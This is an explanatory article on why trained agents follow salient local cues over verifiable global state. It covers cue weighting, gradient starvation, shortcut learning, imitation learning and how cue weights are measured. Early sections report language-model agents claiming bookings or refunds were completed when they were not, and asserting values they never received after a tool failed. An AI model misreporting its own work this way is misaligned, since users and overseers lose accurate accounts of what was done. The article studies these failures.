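# Learned agents' reliance on salient local cues over verified global state

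## What does it mean to follow a local cue against a verified global state?

Trained robots and software agents often have two sources of information about the same fact. One is a nearby signal, such as a status message or an object in view of a camera. The other is a record, map, instruction or measurement that covers the whole situation and that the agent can check. The two usually agree, so which one the agent acts on matters only when they disagree.

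Suppose a traveller asks a customer-service agent built on a large language model to cancel a booking. The agent sends the cancellation to the airline's system, receives the reply "done", and tells the traveller that the booking is cancelled. The database still lists the booking as active because the change never went through. The agent could have discovered this with a single query, but it did not run one.

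That exchange is an illustration, but its parts occur in real logs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs on a public customer-service benchmark, where the final state of the environment decides whether the agent succeeded. In 616 of them, the agent's last message claimed a finished action that had not happened, which Advani calls "false success". One airline agent announced an updated reservation and a refund of $686, but the database had no record of it. Advani sorted the runs by matching phrases in the closing messages, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

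In those runs the agent itself produced the false "done", but a tool can also produce one. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected 156 command-line operations that ask a question before they act, and ran them with the input closed so that no answer could arrive. Eighteen returned status 0, the conventional code for success, without performing the action. For example, the clean-up command in Docker, a program that runs software in containers, removed nothing and still returned 0. Those 18 were about three in ten of the 61 operations that ended without an error code. The rate should be much lower for commands that don't ask a question.

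### Agents, cues and states

An agent here is a system that observes, acts, and observes again. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* quotes the AI company Anthropic's definition of language-model agents as "models using tools in a loop". A game-playing program or a robot arm follows the same loop, with button presses or joint movements in place of tools.

The agent's policy is the rule that turns everything it has observed so far, h, into its next action, a. Researchers write it as π(a | h), the probability of choosing action a after observing h, and training adjusts it. An observation is whatever reaches the agent at each step. The state is how things actually stand, which the policy can access only through observations. This gap is easy to forget with software. The harness is the program that runs the agent's tool calls and returns the results. Yang and colleagues distinguish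 between what a process does, what the harness records, and what the agent reports. When there is no terminal, seven of the eight harnesses they tested close a program's input, and a skipped action can then look identical to a completed one to the agent.

A local cue is a signal, not necessarily nearby in space, that is available when the agent acts and bears on only part of the situation. The global state is the facts about the whole situation that determine which action is right. In one web task from *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computer interfaces, the agent has to filter a table of invoices by payment status and currency. The menus display the right choices as soon as the agent picks them, but the choices take effect only after the agent clicks that table's Apply button. The menu display is the local cue, and the applied filter setting is the global state.

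A fact is verified if the agent has confirmed it, or could confirm it, through a source independent of the local cue. Repeating the same query does not count. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) studies web services that ignore a misnamed filter and return a count that is too large, in a well-formed reply with a success code. In the paper's benchmark, the fault repeats on every call, so a second call returns the same wrong number. The paper's test instead compares different queries whose answers must be consistent. Suppose 120 samples meet condition A. The agent requests the number that meet both A and B, but the service ignores B and returns 120. The agent then requests the number that meet A but not B, and the service again filters only by A and returns 120. The two counts should add up to 120 but add up to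 240, so at least one is wrong. The test can miss a fault that keeps the sums consistent. For database changes, the equivalent test is to check that a read after a write returns the new value. Dip and colleagues list that check, which would have caught the false cancellation, but did not test it.

Salience is how strongly a cue draws a given learner's response, whatever the cue's reliability, so it depends on the learner as well as the cue. A flashing red banner stands out to a person, but a language model that receives the page as text gets only a few more characters, and a stray "success" in a log line may affect it more. Salience also differs between models. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four models that take both images and text the same questions, each with a passage supporting one answer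 and a picture supporting another. Two of the models favoured the passage more than the other two did. One model, Qwen3.5-4B, favoured the picture for document images and the passage for real-world scenes. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how far any of these models differs from a person. A cue's salience to a network depends largely on training, where it matters how easily the network can extract a feature (availability) and how well that feature predicted the right answer (predictivity).

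### How much weight a cue deserves

To claim that an agent leaned too hard on a cue, one needs to know how hard it should have leaned. For quantities such as an angle or a length, perception research has a standard answer. Each cue yields an estimate with some scatter around the true value, which its standard deviation σ measures, and the weight of cue i is

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all cues).

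The rule follows from minimizing the variance of the combined estimate. For two cues with weights w and 1 − w, that variance is w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂². Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), which matches the rule for two cues.

A pilot in cloud feels level, at 0° of bank, but the error in that feeling has a standard deviation (σ) of 10°. The attitude indicator, which shows the plane's pitch and bank against the horizon, reads 30° of bank with a σ of 1°. Each is weighted by 1/σ², which is 0.01 for the feeling and 1 for the instrument, so the feeling gets just under 1% of the total weight and the instrument gets the rest. The best estimate is 29.7°. A pilot who splits the difference at 15° gives the feeling a weight of 50%, about fifty times what it should get. *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation* applies the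 same weighting to sight and the inner ear's sense of movement.

People can come close to this standard. Ernst and Banks (2002) had observers judge the height of a ridge that they both saw and felt, and added noise to the picture in steps. The observers could tell apart heights that differed by about 8.5% using touch alone, and by 4% with a clean picture to 20% with the noisiest one using sight alone. With these numbers, the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 for the clean picture and 0.15 for the noisiest, and the observers' judgements shifted from sight to touch roughly as predicted.

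Models have a more mixed record. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies the same standard to models that receive an image of a marker and a cue in words. The models gave the image a mean weight of 0.01 to 0.49, where an ideal observer would have given it 0.15 to 0.54, so at least some of them neglected the image. A high score on a task does not rule this out. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) tested nine language models on estimates of length, position and distance. GPT-5 Mini was close to perfect on text but still combined text with images inefficiently.

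A booking is either cancelled or not, and averaging makes no sense for facts of that kind. The standard method is to add log-odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and each independent piece of evidence multiplies them by a factor. Suppose the message is right 80% of the time, whether or not the cancellation went through. A "done" message then multiplies the odds that it went through by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A record that is right 99% of the time and lists the booking as active divides them by 0.99/0.01, or 99. Starting from even odds, the result is 4 to 99, or a 3.9% chance that the cancellation went through. In natural logarithms, the same calculation is 0 + 1.39 − 4.60 = −3.21.

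Barua and colleagues multiply each source's evidence in this sum by a factor β. A β of 1 takes the evidence at face value, and anything above or below 1 is a bias. In the booking case, with the record taken at face value, the agent would need a β of more than 3.3 on the message to favour "done". Fitted to the four models, the rule explained between 69% and 86% of the variation in their preferences, so it describes their behaviour fairly well in addition to setting a norm for it. Unlike a simple tally, the rule also separates how often a model follows a source from how much extra weight it gives that source. A model can give extra weight to the picture and still follow the passage most of the time if the passage contains the stronger evidence, so which source an agent followed is weak evidence about how it weighs them.

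Even odds are rarely the right starting point either. If 95% of cancellations go through, the starting odds are 19 to 1, and the same two pieces of evidence leave a 43% chance that this one did. Above a base rate of about 96%, "done" is more likely to be right than the record. An agent handling a refund should still check again in that case, because these calculations leave out the consequences of being wrong.

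Both formulas assume that the sources err independently. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* notes that this assumption can fail even for the senses, and it often fails in software. If an agent calls the same faulty service twice and counts each reply as 80% reliable, it gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, but if the second reply is a copy of the first, the correct figure is still 80%.

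They also assume that reliabilities are known, but an agent seldom receives a σ with a reading. It has to infer one from experience, which can mislead it when someone else controls the signal. Schneier on Security points out that an agent that reads the web takes observations from people who may want to corrupt it. An attacker chooses when the cue is false, so the cue's average accuracy offers little protection.

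Combining cues in a weighted sum also assumes that they concern the same thing. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, asked nineteen people to locate a flash and a tone presented together. The fitted σ was 2.14° for sight and 9.2° for hearing, so a fixed weighting would shift the tone's perceived location about 95% of the way towards the flash, however far apart they were. Instead, the flash had less effect on where people heard the tone when the two were further apart. A model that first estimates whether the flash and tone have a common source fitted people's answers far better than one that always merges them. Likewise, a "done" may refer to an earlier request or to another passenger's booking, in which case the agent should leave it out of the sum.

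The pilot example doesn't fit the formula well. If both cues had only the assumed random errors, their difference would have a σ of about 10°, and a 30° gap would occur roughly three times in a thousand. A gap that large suggests that one source has a systematic error. In a smooth, balanced turn, that source is usually the pilot's feeling, because the body senses almost no tilt.

### When a failure counts as overreliance

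An agent that acts on a local cue and fails can still have weighed its evidence properly. The failure counts as overreliance when the cue conflicted with global information that the agent could access and that was more reliable than the cue.

When the message and the record point to the same action, an agent that reads only the message behaves like one that reads only the record. To tell these agents apart, researchers construct cases in which the message and the record point to different actions.

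Access to the global state is harder to establish. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply contained a sign of the failure, and when it did, agents reported the failure honestly. An agent with no such sign in its input lacks information, even if it appears to rely blindly on the tool, and weighting its inputs differently would not help.

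*CLASHarness* (2026) meets the condition by design. Its agents receive competing claims from other agents and can search a workspace that contains the deciding fact. In 346 of its 600 tasks, though, that fact exists only inside an image. An agent that opens the image but misreads it has made a perception error, which its score does not distinguish from believing the wrong agent. The services in Dip and colleagues' benchmark only partly meet the condition. They return only a count, so the agent cannot inspect the records behind it. The agent could run the extra comparisons, but nothing in the reply gives it a reason to.

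The need to know which source is more reliable is clearest when a tool's answer contradicts the model's memory, because either can be wrong. *MemToC* (2026) points out that a score recording only which source the model follows cannot distinguish useful deference from harmful deference. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, accordingly use two measures. The adoption rate is how often false content from a tool appears in the agent's final answer. The override rate is the same rate, computed only on items that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries.

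The second measure is much better but still incomplete. An agent should usually trust a search tool that is right far more often than its memory, and it cannot know that an experimenter has tampered with a particular reply unless something in the reply looks wrong. Reliability must therefore be judged on the evidence available when the agent acts. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) handles this well in two of its settings. In one, both sources carry timestamps and the more recent one always matches the truth. In the other, the poorer source is visibly defective, with either half of its numbers missing or a note stating that the observations behind the text are incomplete or corrupted. Following the older or damaged source is much harder to justify in these settings.

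### When the local cue is right

The formulas give the global source no inherent priority. If a delivery robot's map shows an open corridor but its camera shows a wall, the robot should go by the camera, because the map was accurate when surveyed but the corridor may have changed since. If the pilot's indicator has failed and its real σ is 40°, the same calculation that gave 29.7° gives 1.8°. The pilot can use a second instrument to find out which source has failed, which the two readings alone cannot show.

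Database reads can also be out of date. Many systems keep several copies of the same data, and a query sent straight after a successful change can return the old value from a copy that has not yet been updated. An error message can be wrong as well. If a call times out after the change has gone through, the agent may assume it failed and try again, duplicating the change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a wrapper that checks the actual state before any retry. The wrapper produced far fewer duplicates and kept task success high.

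An agent can also corrupt its own records. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines agents that act on withdrawn facts that remain in their memory. A filter that removes withdrawn facts prevents this until the agent records a decision based on one. When the experiment stored such decisions as explicit records, all 356 remained in memory as current and unmarked, so the filter had no basis for removing them. The agent then later consults its own mistake as if it were an independent record.

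A result about local cues means little unless readers know what represented the global state and whether the agent could access it. Every report of such a result should include both facts, whether or not the experiment involved mazes or robots.

| Study | Local cue | What stands for the global state | Could the agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, *RECEIPT* | Exit status of a command | The command's actual effect | Usually, with a further command |
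| Dip and colleagues | A count in a well-formed reply | The true count in the catalogue | Only indirectly, by comparing further counts |
| *CLASHarness* | Claims from other agents | Files and images in the workspace | Yes, if it can read the images |
| Yang, Song and colleagues | A corrupted tool reply | The correct answer | Mostly through its own knowledge or reasoning |
| Barua and colleagues | A passage or a picture | Nothing; neither answer counts as correct | Does not apply |

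## Why does training make some cues count for more than they should?

An agent learns how much weight to give each cue during training, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce the error on the training examples. A cue's influence increases with both its predictivity and its availability, or how easy it is to use, but only predictivity should affect its weight. A model with two inputs is enough to show how availability also affects the weight.

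### A worked example with two features

Suppose the right answer y is either +1 or −1. A local feature takes the value 3 or −3, and its sign matches y in 90% of the training examples. A global feature takes the value 1 or −1 and always equals y. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the two products to get a score, and answers with the score's sign. The local feature's larger scale makes it more available, because even a small weight on it has a large effect on the score.

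Training minimizes the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score times y and is positive when the answer is right. One gradient step of size η changes each weight by η times the average of error × y × feature value. The error is 1/(1 + e^m), the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. With both weights at zero, the error is 0.5 on every example, so after the first step

local weight = 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) × η = 1.2η

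global weight = 0.5 × 1 × η = 0.5η.

Multiplying each weight by its feature's scale gives a contribution to the score of 3.6η from the local feature and 0.5η from the global one. The local feature is less reliable but has about seven times the influence, so the model gets every example wrong in which the two features conflict. Scale counts twice because it affects both how much the weight changes in training and how much the feature then adds to the score.

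Further steps correct this, because the conflict examples now have the largest errors and pull the local weight down. With η = 0.1, the global feature overtakes the local one after roughly 100 steps. The local contribution then settles near 1.1 while the global one keeps growing, so the local share shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the weights have the same proportions as the maximum-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give m ≥ 1 on every example. Agreeing examples require 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and conflict examples require −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 0 for the local feature and w₂ = 1 for the global one.

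Without the conflict examples, both features always match y. Every gradient step then changes the local and global weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and the features' contributions to the score stay in the ratio 9 to 1, however long training runs and however many examples of this kind it uses. Any other split with the same total would fit the training data equally well, so nothing in the data favours the global feature. When a conflict turns up in use, the model gets it wrong. The model cannot learn the right weighting from data without conflicts, which is why some training methods add conflict cases on purpose.

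A handful of conflicts may not be enough either, because a large network can memorize them. Suppose each example also has a unique quirk with a scale of 3. With one conflict among a very large number of agreeing examples, the maximum-margin solution fits the conflict mostly through its quirk. On new examples, the local feature contributes 0.64 to the score and the global one 0.36, so the model still gets new conflicts wrong. With two conflicts, the two features contribute equally. With ten, the local feature contributes 0.18 and the global one 0.82, and the model gets new conflicts right.

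### Gradient starvation

The error term in the gradient step also shrinks as the model improves. In the version without conflicts, the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067 by the time the score reaches 5, and the local feature supplies 4.5 of that score. The global weight now grows about 75 times more slowly than at the start, although the model still barely uses the global feature. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

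They analysed a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also has another. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one alone identifies it with certainty. Suppose training stops once the network's remaining doubt about every member of the class is at most δ. Under the paper's assumptions, the network's confidence in an example that has only the rarer feature is then at most

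1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^λ).

If a tenth of the examples have the rarer feature and training continues to 99.99% confidence, this comes to 72%, compared with 50% for a guess and the 100% that the evidence justifies.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested the idea on images by brightening every dog and darkening every cat in a set of photographs. A standard network trained on these scored 100% on test photographs altered in the same way, but only 43.2% on unaltered ones. The training photographs also showed ears, whiskers and outlines, but the network had learned almost nothing usable from them. The unaltered photographs lack the added brightness cue but don't reverse it, so a network that had also learned the animals' shapes should have done far better.

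In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally defined the effect: one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes. They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved clouds of points. When they shifted the clouds slightly, opening a gap just wide enough for a straight boundary, the network separated them along the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard regularizers did not change this.

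The paper's best-known image test, Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence than it looks, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The task is to sort handwritten digits into low and high, with a colour that usually matches the label in training and usually contradicts it in testing. A network trained the standard way scored 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test. But the designers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network using shape alone could be right at most 75% of the time, while colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of training examples.

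The paper's test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, does not have this problem, because the hair that the network had to classify as blond or dark was visible in the picture. Blond men appeared in only 1,387 training pictures, or 0.85% of the set, so sex was a useful shortcut. Average accuracy was 94.61%, but accuracy on blond men was 40.35%. The pictures that contradicted the shortcut were too rare to change how the network weighted the two cues.

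Pezeshki and colleagues then added a penalty on large scores, which keeps the error from vanishing once one feature fits the data. Accuracy on the group the model classified worst rose to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell to 91.64%. The training data therefore already contained the information about hair. They tuned four settings to get this result, so it is weaker evidence of how well the penalty would work on a problem where nobody knows the shortcut.

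The same effect can be useful because most of the weak features in a training set are accidents of particular examples, and a network that never learns them generalizes better as long as conditions stay the same. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can fit the whole book by learning to follow the arrows. That would do little harm if it also learned chess, but once it predicts every move from the arrows, it has no remaining error from which to learn chess.

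### Availability can outweigh predictivity

Scale is only one source of availability, and real features seldom have a known scale or reliability. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses artificial data in which predictivity and availability can be set separately. Each example starts from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. Each number is drawn from a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, and the feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the class. A larger μ separates the classes better, so a ρ of 0.90 needs a μ of 1.28, while a ρ of 0.85 needs 1.04.

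A second stage turns the two hidden numbers into the network's 100 inputs. It multiplies each number by an amplification factor α and spreads the result along a random direction. In some experiments it also passes a feature through layers of a random network, which makes the feature harder to recover. Neither operation changes how well the feature predicts the class, so any effect on the trained network comes from availability.

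Hermann and colleagues compared the network with the statistically optimal classifier, which still uses the shortcut to some extent. In the paper, the two features have a correlation of 0.6, and their predictivities are 0.90 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut. With these values, the standard formula gives the core feature about two and a half times the shortcut's weight. Hermann and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from −1, for a classifier that uses only the core feature, to +1, for one that uses only the shortcut. They defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance minus the optimal classifier's.

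When two features were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was amplified more. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature even when the shortcut was the poorer predictor, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. In a test where the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and was right 85% of the time, deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

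The effect also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used their colours to represent the two features. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was the less reliable guide. An object's size thus acts much like amplification, which may explain why image networks often rely on backgrounds.

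To test this on photographs, the team used Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label in 99% of training images, and the team varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy. These changes did not affect how often the background matched the label, so predictivity alone cannot explain the improvement.

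The paper also derives a rule for when a more available feature influences the network more than a more predictive one. In a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero), the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ has the greater influence. By that rule, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is more than 1.28/1.04, or about 1.24, times as large. The derivation assumes little scatter in the data and approximates the network's exact formula, and it gives only the direction of the bias, not its size.

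The same analysis finds no bias in linear networks, which is compatible with the bias in the worked example. In the experiments, the two features disagreed often enough for a linear model to learn the right weights, as it does in the worked example once the data include conflicts. The theorem measures whether rescaling a feature changes the pattern of the predictions, apart from their overall size, and a linear network in this setting has only one pattern. Its predictions still weight each feature by the square of its scale, as in the 9 to 1 split above, but this does not affect the measure.

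### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The theorem relies on the neural tangent kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how much a small training step on example x′ changes the network's output on example x. For a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. In the worked example, two ordinary examples with y = +1 both have the features (3, 1), so the kernel between them is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. A conflict example with the same answer has the features (−3, 1), so its kernel with an ordinary example is −9 + 1 = −8. Each step on one of these ordinary examples therefore raises the scores of the others by 10 units and lowers the conflict example's score by 8 units, away from the correct answer.

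In very wide networks the kernel barely changes during training, so we can solve for how the network learns. The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the examples that training can strengthen or weaken independently. Each has an eigenvalue λ. With squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, so patterns with large eigenvalues are learned first.

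Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They prove this for linear networks on clustered data in which most examples belong to clusters that the shortcut fits. Suppose 95% of the examples lie around one centre and 5% around another, with the centres in perpendicular directions at distance 1 from the origin and a variance of 0.25 around each. The eigenvalues are 0.25 + 0.95 = 1.20 and 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so the network learns the majority's feature four times as fast.

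The feature with the early lead keeps it. After training with squared error, its weight is 0.95/1.20 = 0.79, while the other feature's weight is 0.05/0.30 = 0.17. Both weights would be 1 if the examples had no scatter around their centres, so the imbalance comes from the scatter, and more training cannot remove it.

Researchers disagree about what causes shortcuts, but vanishing error is not the only cause. Earlier work attributed shortcuts to the tendency of logistic loss towards maximum-margin solutions, which can favour a shortcut when the network can memorize the exceptions. If that were the whole cause, a strong enough penalty on large scores should remove the shortcut. However, Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that, as the penalty grows, the relative weights approach those from squared-error training, which still favour the majority's feature. This is compatible with Pezeshki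 and colleagues' result on blond men, which shows that a well-chosen penalty can help a great deal.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Lim and colleagues scored how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel's leading patterns and found higher scores for shortcut labels than for true ones. With logistic loss on Waterbirds, the gap was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 over five runs, which is too noisy to mean much. With squared error, the gap was 0.018 with a spread of 0.008. They had also chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's test predictions, which partly guaranteed that the labels would match those predictions.

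According to the paper, its score can fail when a dataset contains several shortcuts. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch first learned to call every bird a landbird, which was right for most of the training set. This was itself a shortcut, and its predictions matched the true labels more closely than they matched the background labels. The background therefore scored lower on availability than the true labels, even though the network's final predictions followed the background more closely, so a developer relying on the score would have overlooked the background's influence.

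### Copying an expert without the expert's reasons

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce an expert's recorded actions. The recording shows what the expert did and some of what was visible at the time, but not what caused the action. The policy can therefore learn to act on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, a failure called causal confusion.

Suppose a clerk cancels a booking, checks the database on a second screen, and then tells the customer it is cancelled. A recording that leaves out the second screen shows only a "done" message followed by a confirmation. A policy trained on such recordings will confirm whenever it sees "done". Adding the second screen to the recordings would not be enough to prevent this, because the message and the database almost always agree and the message may be much easier to use.

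Sometimes the misleading cue predicts the recorded action better than the real cause does. If a driver changes action once every 50 video frames, a policy that repeats the previous action matches 98% of the frames. It would score very well on test recordings, but after stopping at a red light it would never start again. Once the policy is driving, its own actions become its inputs, so it can keep repeating a single mistake.

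Agents that learn from reward can pick up accompanying cues in much the same way. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) describes agents trained on a version of Pong in which every game unfolded identically. A bar at the top of the screen showed the frame count, so an agent could win by memorizing which move went with which count. The global state was the position of the ball and paddles, which was always visible.

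When games began from unfamiliar positions, an agent trained on the full screen lost 0.655 of its reward, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss. An agent trained with the bar hidden lost 0.001. Hüyük and colleagues recovered 0.652 of the 0.655 by retraining only the part of the first agent that turns features into actions. The agent's image-processing layers had therefore extracted the information it needed about the game, but the part that chose its actions relied too much on a worse cue instead of using that information properly.

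A second experiment used mazes in which the colour of the key and door always matched the door's position during training, but both were grey in testing. An agent that could see everything lost 0.911, while one whose images showed the key and door as grey from the start lost nothing. A third agent trained with decoy doors that hid the true one, so colour was the only useful guide. It lost 0.837, and it recovered most of that (0.607) only when the experimenters also retrained its image-processing layers. Its failure looks like the first agent's, but it could not see where the true door was, so it had no better cue to neglect.

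Reducing the number of channels in the internal representation of the agent that saw everything left its total loss about the same. Irrelevant details affected the agent less, but its image-processing layers came to depend more on colour.

### Does pretraining or scale help?

If availability depends on what a network can already extract, earlier training should change it. Lim and colleagues tested this with photographs of cats and dogs in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour. When the same network was first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it relied more on which animal was shown, and the true labels had higher availability throughout. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the network had already learned the right feature.

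That advantage doesn't carry over to every task. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 in the same paper recognized 93% of waterbirds on water but only 47% of waterbirds on land. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that pretraining helped but that a pretrained ResNet-50 still responded to changes in the background. Their comparison used a larger network with its earlier layers frozen, so it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

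Making a model larger may not by itself reduce the bias, since greater depth increased it in Hermann and colleagues' small networks. Those experiments held the training data fixed, whereas large models usually also train on far more varied data, which may contain the conflicts that a small dataset lacks. Pretraining can also make the wrong feature easier to use, so the order of an agent's training tasks can affect which cue it later follows.

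## How can the weight an agent gives each cue be measured?

An agent's training history gives only a rough idea of which cue it will follow. To find a cue's weight in a particular agent, researchers have to change the cues and count how often the agent follows each one.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room through one of two doors. The lamp above each door is the local cue. A stored floor plan, which a surveyor has checked, can mark either door as the exit. The plan represents the global state, and the robot can consult it at any time. The standard design has four conditions, and testing each cue alone takes two sets of trials.

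| Condition | Lamp | Plan | What the trials measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cue alone | On above one door | Marks no door | How well the robot can use the lamp |
| | Off above both doors | Marks one door | How well the robot can use the plan |
| Agreement | On above one door | Marks the same door | Whether the robot copes with both cues at once |
| Conflict | On above one door | Marks the other door | Which cue wins |
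| Neither | Off above both doors | Marks no door | Habits and overlooked cues |

Researchers run the single-cue trials first, because a conflict between two cues shows little about how the robot weighs them if it cannot use one of them. They then run the remaining trials in random order and use each door equally often. The override rate for language-model agents also includes a check that the agent can use each cue on its own.

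When neither cue is present, the robot should choose each door about half the time. If it goes right in 70% of these trials, it has a habit of turning right or is using a cue that the researchers overlooked, such as daylight under the door. If the lamp were also on the right in every conflict trial, that habit would look like reliance on the lamp.

The robot also must not learn during the test, so researchers freeze its parameters and clear its memory between trials. An agent that remembers earlier trials may work out which cue the test rewards. The same design works for people, such as pilots whose sense of balance conflicts with an instrument, except that researchers can't clear a person's memory between trials.

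### From choices to weights

Suppose the researchers run 200 conflict trials. The robot goes to the lamp's door 120 times and to the plan's door 60 times, and it stops without choosing 20 times. The simplest measure is the local share, or the lamp's share of the trials in which the robot followed either cue:

120 / (120 + 60) = 67%.

With 180 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 74%. The share leaves out the 20 trials in which the robot stopped, so a study should report those too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that an image network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same share as one that names 80% and 20%, even though the first network hardly uses either cue.

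Logistic regression uses all the conditions together. Let L be 1 if the lamp on the right is on, −1 if the one on the left is on, and 0 if both are off. Let G describe the plan's mark in the same way. The model is

ln(P(right) / P(left)) = a + bL + cG,

where a is the robot's habit of turning right, b is the lamp's weight and c is the plan's weight. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. Trials in which the robot stops need a separate model.

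If the robot has no habit and is right 95% of the time with the lamp alone, b is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. If it is right 90% of the time with the plan alone, c is ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20. When the two cues conflict, subtracting c from b gives 0.75, or odds of about 2.1 to 1 in the lamp's favour, so the model predicts a local share of 68%, close to the 67% observed. This share of choices overstates the lamp's share of the total weight, which is only 57%.

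Conflict trials alone cannot determine these weights because they measure only the difference between b and c. Weights of 0.80 and 0.05 have the same difference, but a robot with those weights would be right only 69% of the time with the lamp alone and 51% with the plan alone.

Now suppose the robot scores 95% with the lamp alone but 55% with the plan alone, where guessing would score 50%. Then it chose the lamp's door more often in the conflict trials mostly because it cannot read the plan, so those trials are poor evidence that it prefers the lamp to a plan it understands. The 60 choices of the plan's door are also poor evidence that it used the plan, because with only two doors, the robot picks the plan's door whenever it doesn't follow the lamp.

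A local share of 67% is lower than this robot's single-cue scores predict. Those scores give weights of 2.94 for the lamp and 0.20 for the plan, which imply a local share of 94%. Perhaps the mark on the plan distracts the robot from the lamp, or perhaps the robot makes better use of the plan when a lamp is on. The agreement trials can distinguish these explanations. If the lamp's weight has fallen enough to explain the 67%, the robot should be right in about 75% of agreement trials. If the plan's weight has risen instead, it should be right in more than 99%.

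An agent can follow one cue more often because it can't recognize the other. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) tested the image network ResNet-50 on pictures that combined the texture of one object with the shape of another. The network followed the texture 55% of the time when both cues were familiar and 70% of the time when only the texture was. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the network gave texture more weight, because the shape was unfamiliar.

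We can use the log-odds rule to judge whether these weights amount to overreliance. In the booking example, the lamp is 80% reliable and the plan is 99% reliable, so the lamp should get about 0.3 times the plan's weight. The robot that could read both cues gave the lamp 1.34 times the plan's weight, more than four times the ratio it should have used. Comparing ratios is safer than comparing the weights themselves, because an agent that chooses more randomly has smaller b and c even if it balances the cues the same way.

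An agent that always takes the action it rates highest may follow the lamp in every conflict trial, and then no finite weights fit its choices. Researchers can instead weaken the lamp in steps, as Ernst and Banks did with vision, and find the brightness at which the agent starts to follow the plan.

### The texture and shape dispute

The best-known conflict trials come from image recognition. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50 classified the result as an Indian elephant. Texture is a local cue because a small patch is enough to show it, and shape stands for the global state because it depends on the whole object. The network had access to both cues. Neither answer counts as correct,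 so the test measures a preference rather than an error.

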